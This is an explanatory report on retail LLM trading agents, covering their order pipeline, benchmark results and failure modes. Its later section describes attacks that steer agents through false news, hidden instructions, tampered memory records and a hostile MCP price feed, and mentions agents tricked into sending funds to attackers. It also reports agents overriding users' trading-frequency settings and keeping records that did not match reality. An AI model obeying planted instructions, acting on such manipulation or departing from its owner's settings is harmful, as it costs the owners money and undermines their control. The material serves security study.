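# LLM trading agents in equity markets: what can go wrong, and how limits on orders, credit and payments could contain it

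## What is an LLM trading agent, and how does its strategy become an order?

An LLM trading agent is a system in which a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads information, decides on trades and can send orders through software tools. Computers have traded shares for decades, but a private person can now state an aim in ordinary English and leave the system to work out which shares to buy, how many and when. Retail brokers, which serve private investors rather than funds, began offering such agents in spring 2026.

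An agent with access to an account can lose its owner's money through error or because somebody fooled it. It can also break market rules, or buy and sell in step with thousands of similar agents. One response is to limit what the agent can buy, borrow or pay, using controls that the model cannot change. "Financial gating" is a convenient name for this, though not an established term in law or finance. Following a single order from the customer's instruction to the market helps show where such controls could sit.

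### Brokers, orders and borrowed money

A broker holds a customer's cash and securities and sends the customer's orders to the market. An exchange matches buy orders with sell orders. However, US brokers send many orders from small investors to trading firms that fill them without an exchange.

A market order tells the broker to trade immediately at whatever price is available, so the trade is almost certain to happen but the customer can't be sure of the price. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, so the trade may not happen. In a short sale, the trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the share price can rise. Margin is money borrowed from a broker to hold securities, with the account as collateral. If a customer buys $20,000 of shares with $10,000 of her own money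 and $10,000 of margin, she loses 20% of her own money when the shares fall by 10%.

### The agent's cycle

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into an account reserved for an agent and asks it to trade shares of mid-sized US companies based on news and social media, revising its plan daily. Mid-sized usually means a market value of roughly $2 billion to $10 billion. These companies get less press coverage than Apple or Nvidia, and fewer of their shares are traded, so one story can move the price a lot. The customer and the trades below are invented.

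The cycle is standard. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding into the next round. Only 80 of the studies described systems that both produced tradable actions and tried them in a backtest (a trial on past market data), a simulation or live trading.

Software around the model collects prices, company filings, news stories and posts, and places them in the model's input. It also fetches the state of the account. An agent connected to the US broker Robinhood can read the account's value, positions, balances, buying power and order history, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The add-ons that Robinhood (2026) announced in September include a feed of congressional trading for 10 dollars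 a month and, for 8 dollars, a service that tracks stories emerging from social media chatter about thousands of US stocks. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so a person or program chooses what it will read before it starts reasoning.

The agent then forms a view, which the model writes out. Suppose a maker of industrial pumps, trading at 40 dollars a share, has announced a large contract, and posts about it are enthusiastic. The model might conclude that next week's earnings report will beat expectations. Some designs put more work into this step than others. Xia and colleagues distinguish reactive reasoning from reflective reasoning, in which the system checks a candidate trade against past experience, and planning-driven reasoning, in which it considers what might follow from the trade. Some designs also divide the work among several agents, as in TradingAgents, a 2024 system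 that the survey uses as an illustration. Its model-driven agents are arranged in a hierarchy of roles, and together they pick trades, size them and control risk.

Our agent then plans its trades. It proposes to buy 25 shares of the pump maker today at no more than 40 dollars each, which would use a tenth of the account. It will buy 25 more after the earnings report if sales have grown, and sell all its shares if the price drops to 36 dollars. This is a multi-step strategy because its later trades depend on the earlier ones, on information that does not exist yet, and on the agent's record of what it has done.

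A language model produces only text, so to trade, it writes a structured request that names one of the broker's tools and fills in the ticker symbol, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares, the order type and the price. An example is a limit order to buy 25 shares at 40 dollars. Ordinary software reads the request and forwards it to the broker, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services such as brokerage accounts. The broker's systems then handle the request much as if the customer had entered it on her phone, checking, for instance, that the account holds enough cash.

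The strategy becomes an order at that handover. The broker receives only a handful of fields, without the pump contract, the enthusiastic posts or the conditional second purchase. If the customer runs an outside agent, the broker may be unable to tell a carefully researched purchase from one based on a joke somebody posted. It can still check the order's size, price and type, and whether the account can pay for it.

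The surrounding software has to record the broker's reply. For example, only 15 of the 25 shares may have been bought, at 39.90 dollars, with the order for the other ten still open. The model will have this information tomorrow only if the software stores it and puts it back into the input. Xia and colleagues describe three forms of memory: the working memory of the current session, a store that the system searches for entries similar in meaning to the present situation, and structured knowledge bases. If the record shows 25 shares when the account holds 15, every later step of the plan will be based on the wrong number of shares.

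The next morning the agent starts the cycle again, reading the new prices, posts and filings alongside yesterday's notes. It may keep the plan, cancel the open order or drop the pump maker altogether.

### How this differs from older automated trading

In a conventional trading algorithm, a programmer writes the rules in advance. A simple algorithm might buy a share when its average price over the last 50 days rises above its average over the last 200, and sell when the share's price falls 5 percent below the purchase price. The same data always produce the same order, and the programmer can test the rule on ten years of past prices before trading with it. Investment firms also use machine-learning models whose workings are much harder to inspect. As Xia and colleagues note, these models conventionally predict a price or a return, and do so without an explicit chain of reasoning. People or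 fixed rules then decide what to do with the prediction.

The customer with 10,000 dollars has given no such rule. The instruction "Trade on news and social media" leaves open which news counts, how much to buy and when to give up, so the model decides all of this again in every cycle. The agent can therefore respond to information nobody thought to program for, such as a lawsuit on page 60 of a filing, but nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Even two runs on the same morning's news may produce different orders, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

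Not all products sold as "agents" work this way. In its launch announcement, Public (2026), a New York broker, gave the sample instruction to buy call and put options that expire the same day if SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, drops more than 1 percent in the first half hour of trading. (A call gains value when the price rises, and a put gains value when it falls.) The AI asks follow-up questions, helps the customer set the timing and triggers, and turns the answers into a workflow, which Public promises to execute "exactly as defined". The language model mainly translates the customer's instruction into a rule fixed in advance, which the customer can inspect before switching it on. Many of the things that can go wrong with trading agents apply chiefly to those that instead reread the news each morning and make a new decision.

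Neither sort has much in common with high-frequency trading, in which specialist firms place and cancel orders within millionths of a second, often from machines housed beside the exchange's own, and profit from tiny price differences. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so even a short answer can take seconds. A design in which several models read one another's work before anyone trades needs many answers for one decision. LLM agents are therefore better suited to strategies that play out over hours or days. Once an agent has decided and sent a market order, however, the order executes as fast as anybody else's.

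### Who offers them, and how many people use them

Public began rolling out its agents to selected members on 31 March 2026, with a waiting list for the rest. The agents can watch markets, place trades and move cash. Another sample instruction is to sweep any bank balance above 20,000 dollars into an investment portfolio.

Robinhood (2026) followed on 27 May by announcing a different arrangement, in which customers could connect their own AI agents to the broker for both trading and credit card purchases. The Decoder reported that these agents included Anthropic's Claude and the programming tool Cursor, and that the first version traded only shares, with options and cryptocurrency to come. Setting it up required a desktop computer and some confidence with software. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that Robinhood wanted early adopters to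 bring their own tools and hoped to learn from them.

Four months later, on 29 September, the company presented Robinhood Agents for everybody else. These agents are built into its app and need no linking. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account, picks a model and types instructions. By default the customer must approve every trade, but this can be switched off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the available models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The instructions ranged from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a Loop, which is a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, for instance by checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. A Loop closely resembles the daily revision in the 10,000-dollar example. Robinhood listed Loops as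 coming soon.

Accounts differ on when the in-app agents would reach customers. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week, whereas Robinhood promised the product "soon" to eligible US customers. On 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that customers could now trade through an agent without leaving the app, and that the in-app functions were still at an early stage, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the third-quarter earnings call.

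According to Roberts, the investment platform eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, like Public, let users connect their own agents through MCP by late September. He called Robinhood the only brokerage so far to offer agents for non-technical customers at scale.

The adoption figures come almost entirely from Robinhood, which benefits from large ones. Robinhood reported in late September that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described the second figure as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which cannot be right if it means trades, because reading a balance or looking up a price also counts as using a tool. The figure works out at about 200 uses per account per day, which an agent could reach by checking a few share prices every 15 minutes without buying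 anything.

The money in agentic accounts is a better measure of adoption than clicks. On the October call, Tenev said customers held over 250 million dollars in these accounts, and pointed out that the accounts start empty, so customers had to decide to move money in. He also said that the adoption curves were getting steeper, but gave no numbers. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and 383 billion dollars on its platform for October, so agentic accounts make up about 0.5 percent of customers and less than 0.1 percent of assets. Dividing the October assets by the September accounts gives an average of about 1,700 dollars, well below the balance of the customer with 10,000 dollars. The true average is probably lower still, since more customers will have opened accounts in between. Many people seem to be trying out agentic trading with money they can spare.

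Running costs take a larger share of small accounts. Robinhood offers GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026. For the other models, customers pay by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent that reads the news every morning uses tokens whether or not it trades. Company executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible. A subscription to the social media feed costs 8 dollars a month, or 96 dollars a year, so an account of 10,000 dollars must earn almost 1 percent to pay for it, and an account of 1,700 dollars nearly 6 percent.

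Professional investors have been more cautious. In a speech in Frankfurt reported by The Brussels Times, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said that 5 percent of asset managers surveyed this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Because that figure includes firms whose AI only recommends, the share that lets it trade may be smaller. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, but Lagarde said they mostly use it in ways that leave it little autonomy. She added that agents are beginning to take on more discretion, including over trading strategies.

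## How well do these agents trade, and why do multi-step strategies fail without an attacker?

In the most careful tests so far, LLM trading agents have not beaten a cheap index fund by more than luck would explain. Many made money, mostly by holding shares while the market was rising. Plenty of published results look better, often because of how the researchers ran the test.

### How a backtest flatters an agent

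Backtests of a language model are unreliable because the model may have read about the test period in training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. The model named the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For dates after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. An agent backtested on 2022 is therefore partly recalling what happened. Researchers can hide company names and dates, which helps somewhat, or test only on months after training ended, which leaves them with little data.

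News can also arrive too early in a backtest. Companies often publish their results just after the market closes at 4 pm. If the researcher matches news to prices by date, the agent can trade at the 4 pm price on a headline from 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data, buying after a company beat estimates or raised its outlook and selling short after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07 percent when each headline appeared at its true time and the trade took place at the next opening.

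Leaving out failed companies has a similar effect, known as survivorship bias. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large today. A portfolio with equal amounts of all 56, held through 2020, would have returned 40 percent, while SPY returned 17 percent. An agent choosing from that list would have looked skilled because the list excludes companies that shrank or went bankrupt.

Finally, real trades cost money and take time to fill. Of the 80 complete trading systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed, only 47 included explicit trading costs, 47 included a description of how orders were filled, and 48 included controls for failed companies. The typical return reported in this literature is therefore probably too high.

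### What the main tests found

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER and used it to test two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. They ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are 2024 models, so the scores are dated. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla shares was 62 percent over six months from October 2022, while the shares fell by 20 percent. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem with GPT-4o, it gained 5 percent.

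They then tested the agents on rolling periods between 2004 and 2024. They drew shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later disappeared from the market, and charged commissions. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7 percent a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5 percent and FinMem lost slightly. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent beat buying and holding, but not by a statistically significant margin. The models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped the agents.

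Newer models did a little better in *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which gave each of 13 models $100,000 to trade shares in 20 large US companies over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. The comparison portfolio held equal amounts of all 20 and returned 0.4 percent. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat it, but in the results eight of the 13 had a higher return, the best of them 2.5 percent. That lead is small, and trading costs, which the simulation did not charge, could reduce it. Returns also varied a lot between repeated runs. With the same 20 shares, GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points.

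Live tests remove the problem of memory, because models can't have seen future prices in training. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) let 21 models each manage a portfolio of 15 large US companies and cash for 50 trading days, ending in October 2025. All 21 made money, with returns between 1.8 and 6.3 percent, but the results include no index fund, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the market itself. Yu and colleagues also recalculated the returns with each agent's decisions applied a few days late, and concluded that the agents were responding to live information. For shares, though, a two-day lag very slightly improved returns, which suggests that the agents' timing was worth little.

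Nof1's Alpha Arena contests used real money. In the first season, six models began with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42 and 59 percent. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the worst loss, ChatGPT's, at 63 percent. The next season moved to US shares. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.20, then unreleased, won with an average gain of 12 percent in two weeks and made money in all four competitions. Nof1 knew the limits of its first season and promised more statistical rigour and more controls in future in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

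Wang's 2026 benchmark is the best of the replacements. It covers a rising market, a long decline, and a crash with a rebound. The agent decides once a week, can hold up to ten of the 56 companies, and pays trading costs. Its orders fill at the next morning's opening price. Wang did 91 runs in total across six models. The table shows average returns, in percent, from the runs that hid names and dates.

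| | January–November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | -3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | -8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | -5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6 | -1.6 | 10.6 |
| SPY | 12.1 | -18.6 | 17.2 |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0 | -5.9 | 67.4 |

The agents lost less than the index in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. The same caution hurt them in 2020. On average they had 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at the bottom in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

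Wang then split each return into the part explained by the market and well-known investing styles, such as favouring growth companies, and a remainder called alpha, which would include any skill at picking shares. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was minus 2.3 percent a year. When Wang replaced each traded share with a random one from the same sector, the results were about as good. Removing the news made no measurable difference to returns either, although the models that traded actively all preferred companies with good news.

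This is a preprint by one author, and it tested small and mid-sized models rather than the strongest available. It also covers only very large companies, whose news thousands of professionals read at once. News about the mid-sized companies in the earlier 10,000-dollar example might take longer to affect the price, so reading it could be worth more, but the preprint doesn't show that it is.

Evidence from agents in daily use is also unfavorable. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) published the records of two groups of agents that customers configured and the researchers' own company ran. Both groups traded cryptocurrency, and most accounts in the second group used pretend money at live prices. Over one week in August 2026, 15 percent of the second group's active accounts made money, compared with 53 percent of a sample of human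 retail traders on the same exchange.

### How long a record has to be

The usual measure of a strategy's quality is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns (how much they typically vary). A strategy that earns 10 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 1, which is very good.

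A t-statistic measures how far a result stands out from chance, and researchers conventionally want at least 2. Averaging over T years shrinks the uncertainty in the yearly return by the square root of T, so if returns are roughly independent from one year to the next:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √T

With a true ratio of 1, the measured figure therefore takes about four years to reach 2, and with a ratio of 0.5 it takes sixteen. Even after four years, luck will push the measured figure below 2 about half the time. The same formula can test whether an agent beats SPY rather than cash, using the agent's return above SPY and the variation in that gap.

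For a one-year record, the formula implies that the 95 percent range for a measured Sharpe ratio is about 3.9 wide, the same as the median range in Wang's data. A measured ratio of 1 over one year, which is excellent, is therefore compatible with a true ratio of minus 0.9.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated brokerage account gained 34.5 percent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4 percent. Over a period this short, the return above SPY would need an annualized information ratio (its average divided by its volatility) of about 2.9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. The account also had a larger drawdown (fall from an earlier high) than SPY. It ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' reports, so even a real advantage would not be evidence that the models can trade.

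Picking out winners afterwards makes it even easier to mistake luck for skill. If none of the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 accounts had any skill, we would still expect about 3,400 to show a t-statistic above 2, and their owners would be the most likely to publicize their results.

### How small errors add up

An agent can also lose money by carrying out a sensible plan badly. Suppose a strategy has 20 steps, such as reading the balance, finding the sales figure in a filing, calculating the number of shares and recording what the broker filled. If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all 20 steps will succeed in about 67 percent of runs (0.98^20). At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 36 percent.

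"Right" here means doing the step properly, not predicting prices correctly. Agents are much worse at predicting prices. Of the 9,101 trades in Wang's main study, half turned out well against SPY over the following five days.

The calculation overstates the risk when something catches the errors. In StockBench, for instance, the software sent back any set of orders that the account couldn't pay for, and the agent had to revise it. The calculation also overstates the risk when errors come in clusters, because more runs then have none. If one faulty data feed spoils ten steps in one morning, that morning will go very badly, but others may go perfectly.

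The 67 percent figure understates the risk when later steps are harder, perhaps because the agent's notes become long and muddled. Barton and colleagues found that when their agents tried to condense their memory files, the files grew 40 percent of the time. The figure also leaves out how much damage a mistake does. An error in step 2 can spoil the 18 steps that follow, while an error in step 20 may affect only that step.

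### Where the chain breaks

The agent might misread the pump maker's $40 million contract as $400 million and write that in its notes. If it reads the notes the next morning instead of the filing, it will base every later purchase on the wrong number. Barton and colleagues saw similar failures without any attacker. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that had already been deleted, and still cited those instructions three weeks later. Others recorded income from a kind of payment that their trading system never made. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, though this may be because losing agents have more to write about.

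A false record of holdings does more direct damage. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of agents that trade options, found that removing the current portfolio from the agent's input roughly tripled the average maximum drawdown. Records can also go wrong when the software treats a failed request as successful. In one comparison of models by Barton and colleagues, 14.9 percent of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. During one 48-hour period, a technical limit left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders they should have had. If the agent's notes list an order to sell at 36 dollars that the broker never received, the agent will keep holding the position as the price falls, because its notes show the position as protected.

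Prices go out of date much faster than notes. Say the pump maker closes at $40, publishes good results that evening and opens at $44. An agent still working from yesterday's price may send a market order for 25 shares, expecting to pay $1,000, and instead pay $1,100. A limit order at $40 would prevent that, but the agent would miss the trade. Wang found that an hour after a headline appeared, no measurable price movement was left to profit from, so an agent that reads the news once a day is nearly always too late.

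Drift from the customer's mandate is harder to characterize, because agents follow some instructions very well. Wang added a rule to the prompt asking for 30 percent cash in uncertain or risk-averse markets. The rule reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points, worked in all six pairs of runs, and cut the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. Barton and colleagues also found that agents stuck closely to the level of leverage (how large a position is compared with the money backing it) when users named one.

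Agents in the second group used median leverage of five times in both calm and volatile markets, so the exchange forcibly closed 4.3 percent of positions in the most volatile conditions and 0.7 percent in the calmest. Telling agents to calculate how close they were to a forced closure did not change the size of their positions, even though they did the calculation in 45 percent of cases.

Instructions can also conflict. Customers in both groups set a slider for how often to trade and described their strategy in words. In the first group the slider limited the effect of the written strategy, but in the second, agents routinely followed the written strategy over the slider and traded far more often than it allowed. Wang's cash rule was easier to follow because the software rebuilt the prompt for every decision, so the prompt didn't contain weeks of old notes that could conflict with the rule.

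Concentration can build up even when no single trade looks reckless. The agent puts a tenth of the account into the pump maker, then a tenth into its valve supplier and another tenth into a rival, all because of the same news about factory spending. If the news is wrong, the three shares will probably fall together. What the agent is shown can also concentrate its positions. Barton and colleagues displayed nine cryptocurrency contracts in a list of big movers, and those nine accounted for 46.5 percent of new positions, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice.

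Overtrading is another problem. An agent that reconsiders its portfolio every morning can trade every morning, even when nothing has changed. In the FINSABER tests, FinMem spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent, relative to trading results, and Li and colleagues blame these costs for much of FinMem's poor performance. Wang's agents tended to sell too early. The shares they sold beat SPY by an average of 0.32 percent over the next five days.

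Even small charges add up when an agent trades often. At 0.05 percent per trade, the basic charge in Wang's simulation, replacing the whole portfolio every week costs about 5 percent a year, or roughly $520 on a $10,000 account. Frequent trading can do much more damage with leverage. Among Barton and colleagues' agents that chased rising prices, those set to trade most often accounted for 128 of the 205 forced closures in the whole group. Agents with the same style but a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no forced closures.

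## How can false news, social media posts and hidden instructions steer an agent?

An agent that carries out every step correctly can still trade badly if somebody has tampered with what it reads. It may accept false information as fact, such as an invented report that a company is in legal trouble. It may obey a command planted in that material as if its owner had typed it, which is called prompt injection. Or somebody may alter the notes and account records it consults later, so that it reasons from trades that never happened.

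Hidden instructions and false news need different defenses. A filter can search for hidden commands, because genuine news stories rarely contain instructions for trading software. False news contains no such commands, and an agent that acts on it is following the customer's instruction to trade on the news.

### From a false post to an order

Suppose the agent with the $10,000 account has bought its first 25 shares of the pump maker at $40. One morning an anonymous user falsely claims on social media that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, is investigating the company's accounts, and other users repeat the claim. The social media service that the customer pays for sends the agent a one-line summary of these posts. The summary appears in a list of news about the pump maker and doesn't show that every mention of the investigation traces back to one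 anonymous user.

Given the post, the model's reasoning is sensible. An accounting investigation would cast doubt on the sales figures behind the purchase, so the model writes a request to sell all 25 shares immediately. The plan was to sell if the price fell to $36, and it is still $38.50, but the agent is allowed to revise its plan every morning. The broker's software confirms that the account holds 25 shares and passes the order, which doesn't mention the post. The shares sell at $38. That afternoon the company denies the story, and the price returns to $40.

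The customer has missed out on $50, or half a percent of her account. The effects may last longer if the agent has written the false claim "under SEC investigation" in its notes, because it may then skip the second purchase and avoid the company for weeks. An invented takeover offer could cost her more, since the agent might put most of the account into the shares.

### How models respond to one headline

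In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash would sell a stock because of one unsourced report. Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each. A snapshot named a stock (Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil), gave its recent prices, and described a position of 300 shares that the agent had either just bought or was holding at a 3 percent loss. The price had moved by between minus 6 and plus 6 percent in the previous five minutes. Half the snapshots also included the report, which said that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. The model had to reply with an order to buy, sell or hold.

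With the headline, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100 percent. Nearly every sale was of the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold after sharp falls if the position was already losing money, and Gemini often bought more after a fall if the position was new.

Wang and Saxena also tried headlines about a lowered profit forecast and a chief executive's resignation, and a longer prompt in which analysts summarized the situation and a risk manager urged the trader to protect capital. For each combination of headline and prompt, Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 cases and DeepSeek in at least 25. With the longer prompt and no headline, they sold in only four or five. Describing the investor in the prompt made more difference. Across five types of investor, DeepSeek's selling fell to 67 percent of cases and Luna's to 53 percent, because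 the models kept their shares when trading for a buy-and-hold saver or a value investor.

All three models were willing to sell a whole position because of a single unsourced sentence. Selling can be reasonable, since shares usually fall when a real investigation comes to light. The models also had to answer at once, whereas an agent with a search tool could look for a second report, and none of the three is its maker's strongest model. In a simulated market that Wang and Saxena built on the models' responses, a few hundred such agents were enough to crash the price.

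### Old hoaxes, new readers

False news moved markets long before language models. In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, a US technology company, cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes. In 2022 an impostor with a verification mark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and promised free insulin. In 2023 a fake image and report of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media.

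Wang and Saxena replayed all four to the same models, attributing each to its original source and replacing Emulex with the stock in the snapshot. All three models sold everything every time in response to the Emulex release. DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of cases on both the AP post and the Pentagon report, while Gemini sold in 96 percent on the AP post and 90 percent on the Pentagon report. On the Lilly post, Gemini sold in 97 percent of cases, DeepSeek in 25 percent and Luna in none.

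Luna was much more careful about the reported explosions. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon items, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the report needed confirmation. A customer would want that caution, but Luna didn't apply it to the other stories. It usually sold on the unsourced SEC story and always sold on the Emulex release, perhaps because a press release on a wire service looks like confirmation. Most of what a share-trading agent reads is routine company news, so caution about explosions won't often protect it.

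Gemini's 96 percent sell rate comes from a version of the AP post that replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the name left in, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and 98 of its other 116 replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It seems to have remembered the event instead of judging the claim. As in backtesting, memory distorts the result, because a famous hoax makes the model look more careful than it would be with a new one.

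### False news against hidden instructions

False information may steer a trading agent more effectively than prompt injection, which gets most of the attention in AI security. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared the two over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. False information changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent for text written as instructions. Two short invented reports worked on every stock in every repetition. In a test on three stocks, a false item was just as effective when buried among as many as 240 ordinary headlines.

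GPT-4o mini is dated, but newer models were also easy to mislead. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 percent of trials with five of the strongest attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the researchers put it last and labeled it as adversarial, but real feeds don't label false items. When the researchers put the same text first, as an ordinary headline, Claude changed its decision 46 percent of the time.

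These rates measure any change of decision, and the agent usually held no shares, so it often had nothing to sell when bad news arrived. That probably explains why an invented SEC investigation changed only 29 percent of decisions here but made the models with 300 shares sell in 77 to 100 percent of cases.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking. The study tested a team of agents, running mainly on GPT-4.1, on Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla, Apple and Bitcoin during the first quarter of 2026. When fabrications replaced a tenth of the news articles, the attacker got the trade it wanted on 19 to 22 percent of the days when the team would otherwise have done something else. Instructions hidden in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded on 24 to 30 percent of such days. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the study used a different method, so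 it is unclear which attack works better in general.

Small edits to genuine news can also steer an agent. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) altered details such as a figure or the cause of an event, and changed 27 percent of an agent's decisions on Bitcoin data. However, the altered items made up 69 percent of what the agent retrieved, and the attack also rewrote part of the agent's prompt. Someone who can only post online has much less control.

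Attack success rates for general-purpose agents are a poor guide to trading agents. Wang and Saxena measured a 14 percent success rate for direct prompt injection against a trading agent, while earlier work they cite reported 90 percent or more against general models. They attribute the difference to the trading agent's fixed objective, which injected commands did not easily override. But their September paper also cites tests in which hidden instructions still worked on GPT-5-class, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 models, so newer models remain vulnerable. Neither they nor Na and colleagues tested the models used in Robinhood's September demonstration.

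The 14 percent also leaves out the most worrying use of hidden instructions, which is to make an agent send money to an attacker. The agent in that test had no tools, so a command could only change what it bought or sold. But Robinhood's customers can connect agents that make credit card purchases, and Public's agents can move cash. A hidden instruction might get such an agent to send money to a stranger, which a false story about a pump maker would give it no reason to do. Na and colleagues mention agents that controlled live cryptocurrency wallets and transferred funds to attackers after reading malicious text. In *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has to be treated as a payments problem because an error in the model's reasoning can lead to an unauthorized transfer.

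False news can change an agent's trades, but whether the owner loses money depends on how prices then move. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading for an agent with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of margin. One false item made little difference. Repeated false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 at a time. Across six stocks, the average account finished $1,309 ahead of the undisturbed one, mostly because of a large gain on a single stock, but its maximum drawdown was 7.9 percentage points worse. Repeated false bad news left the average account $309 behind.

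### When the agent's own records are wrong

A false entry in a trading agent's records can last longer than a false headline in its feed and influence every later decision. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divided a trading agent into four components: market information, strategy, the record of holdings and trades, and order placement. It reported attacks on the first three. In its simulation, which charged no fees, the agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies, using prices from one October.

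Yan and colleagues compared an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and actions, with a procedural one, which always follows the same stages. The table gives results without and with each disturbance.

| What they changed | Agent | Return (%) | Maximum drawdown (%) | Largest single position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.6 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 4.9 | 80 → 77 |
| Prompt | Adaptive | 7.8 → 0.9 | 2.3 → 8.1 | 39 → 100 |
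| Prompt | Procedural | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 19 → 16 |
| Stored trades | Adaptive | 7.8 → 1.9 | 2.3 → 3.4 | 39 → 43 |
| Stored trades | Procedural | 1.0 → -0.2 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 16 → 15 |
| Reported holdings | Adaptive | 7.8 → 9.8 | 2.3 → 3.1 | 39 → 63 |
| Reported holdings | Procedural | 0.9 → -61.0 | 1.6 → 92.0 | 19 → 100 |

The worst loss came from falsified account data. The researchers made the procedural agent see a holding that never shrank, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed short sales, the agent built up a huge short position in a rising market and lost 61 percent. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock, so it bought more at each step. The stock rose and the agent earned more than it would have without the tampering, so anyone who checked only its returns would have concluded that it was working well.

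False news more than halved the adaptive agent's return but did not concentrate its portfolio further. Genuine news had already raised its largest position from 39 to 80 percent of the portfolio. The prompt attack made the agent trade 391 times instead of 47, but it required access to the agent's prompt, so it is weak evidence of what a social media post can do.

In a further test, Yan and colleagues replaced the adaptive agent's MCP connection for prices and news with a hostile one. False prices showed Microsoft and Apple falling about 60 percent in a day, and the agent spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. When the false prices recovered the next day, it sold everything. The day after that, it made no trades because it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio.

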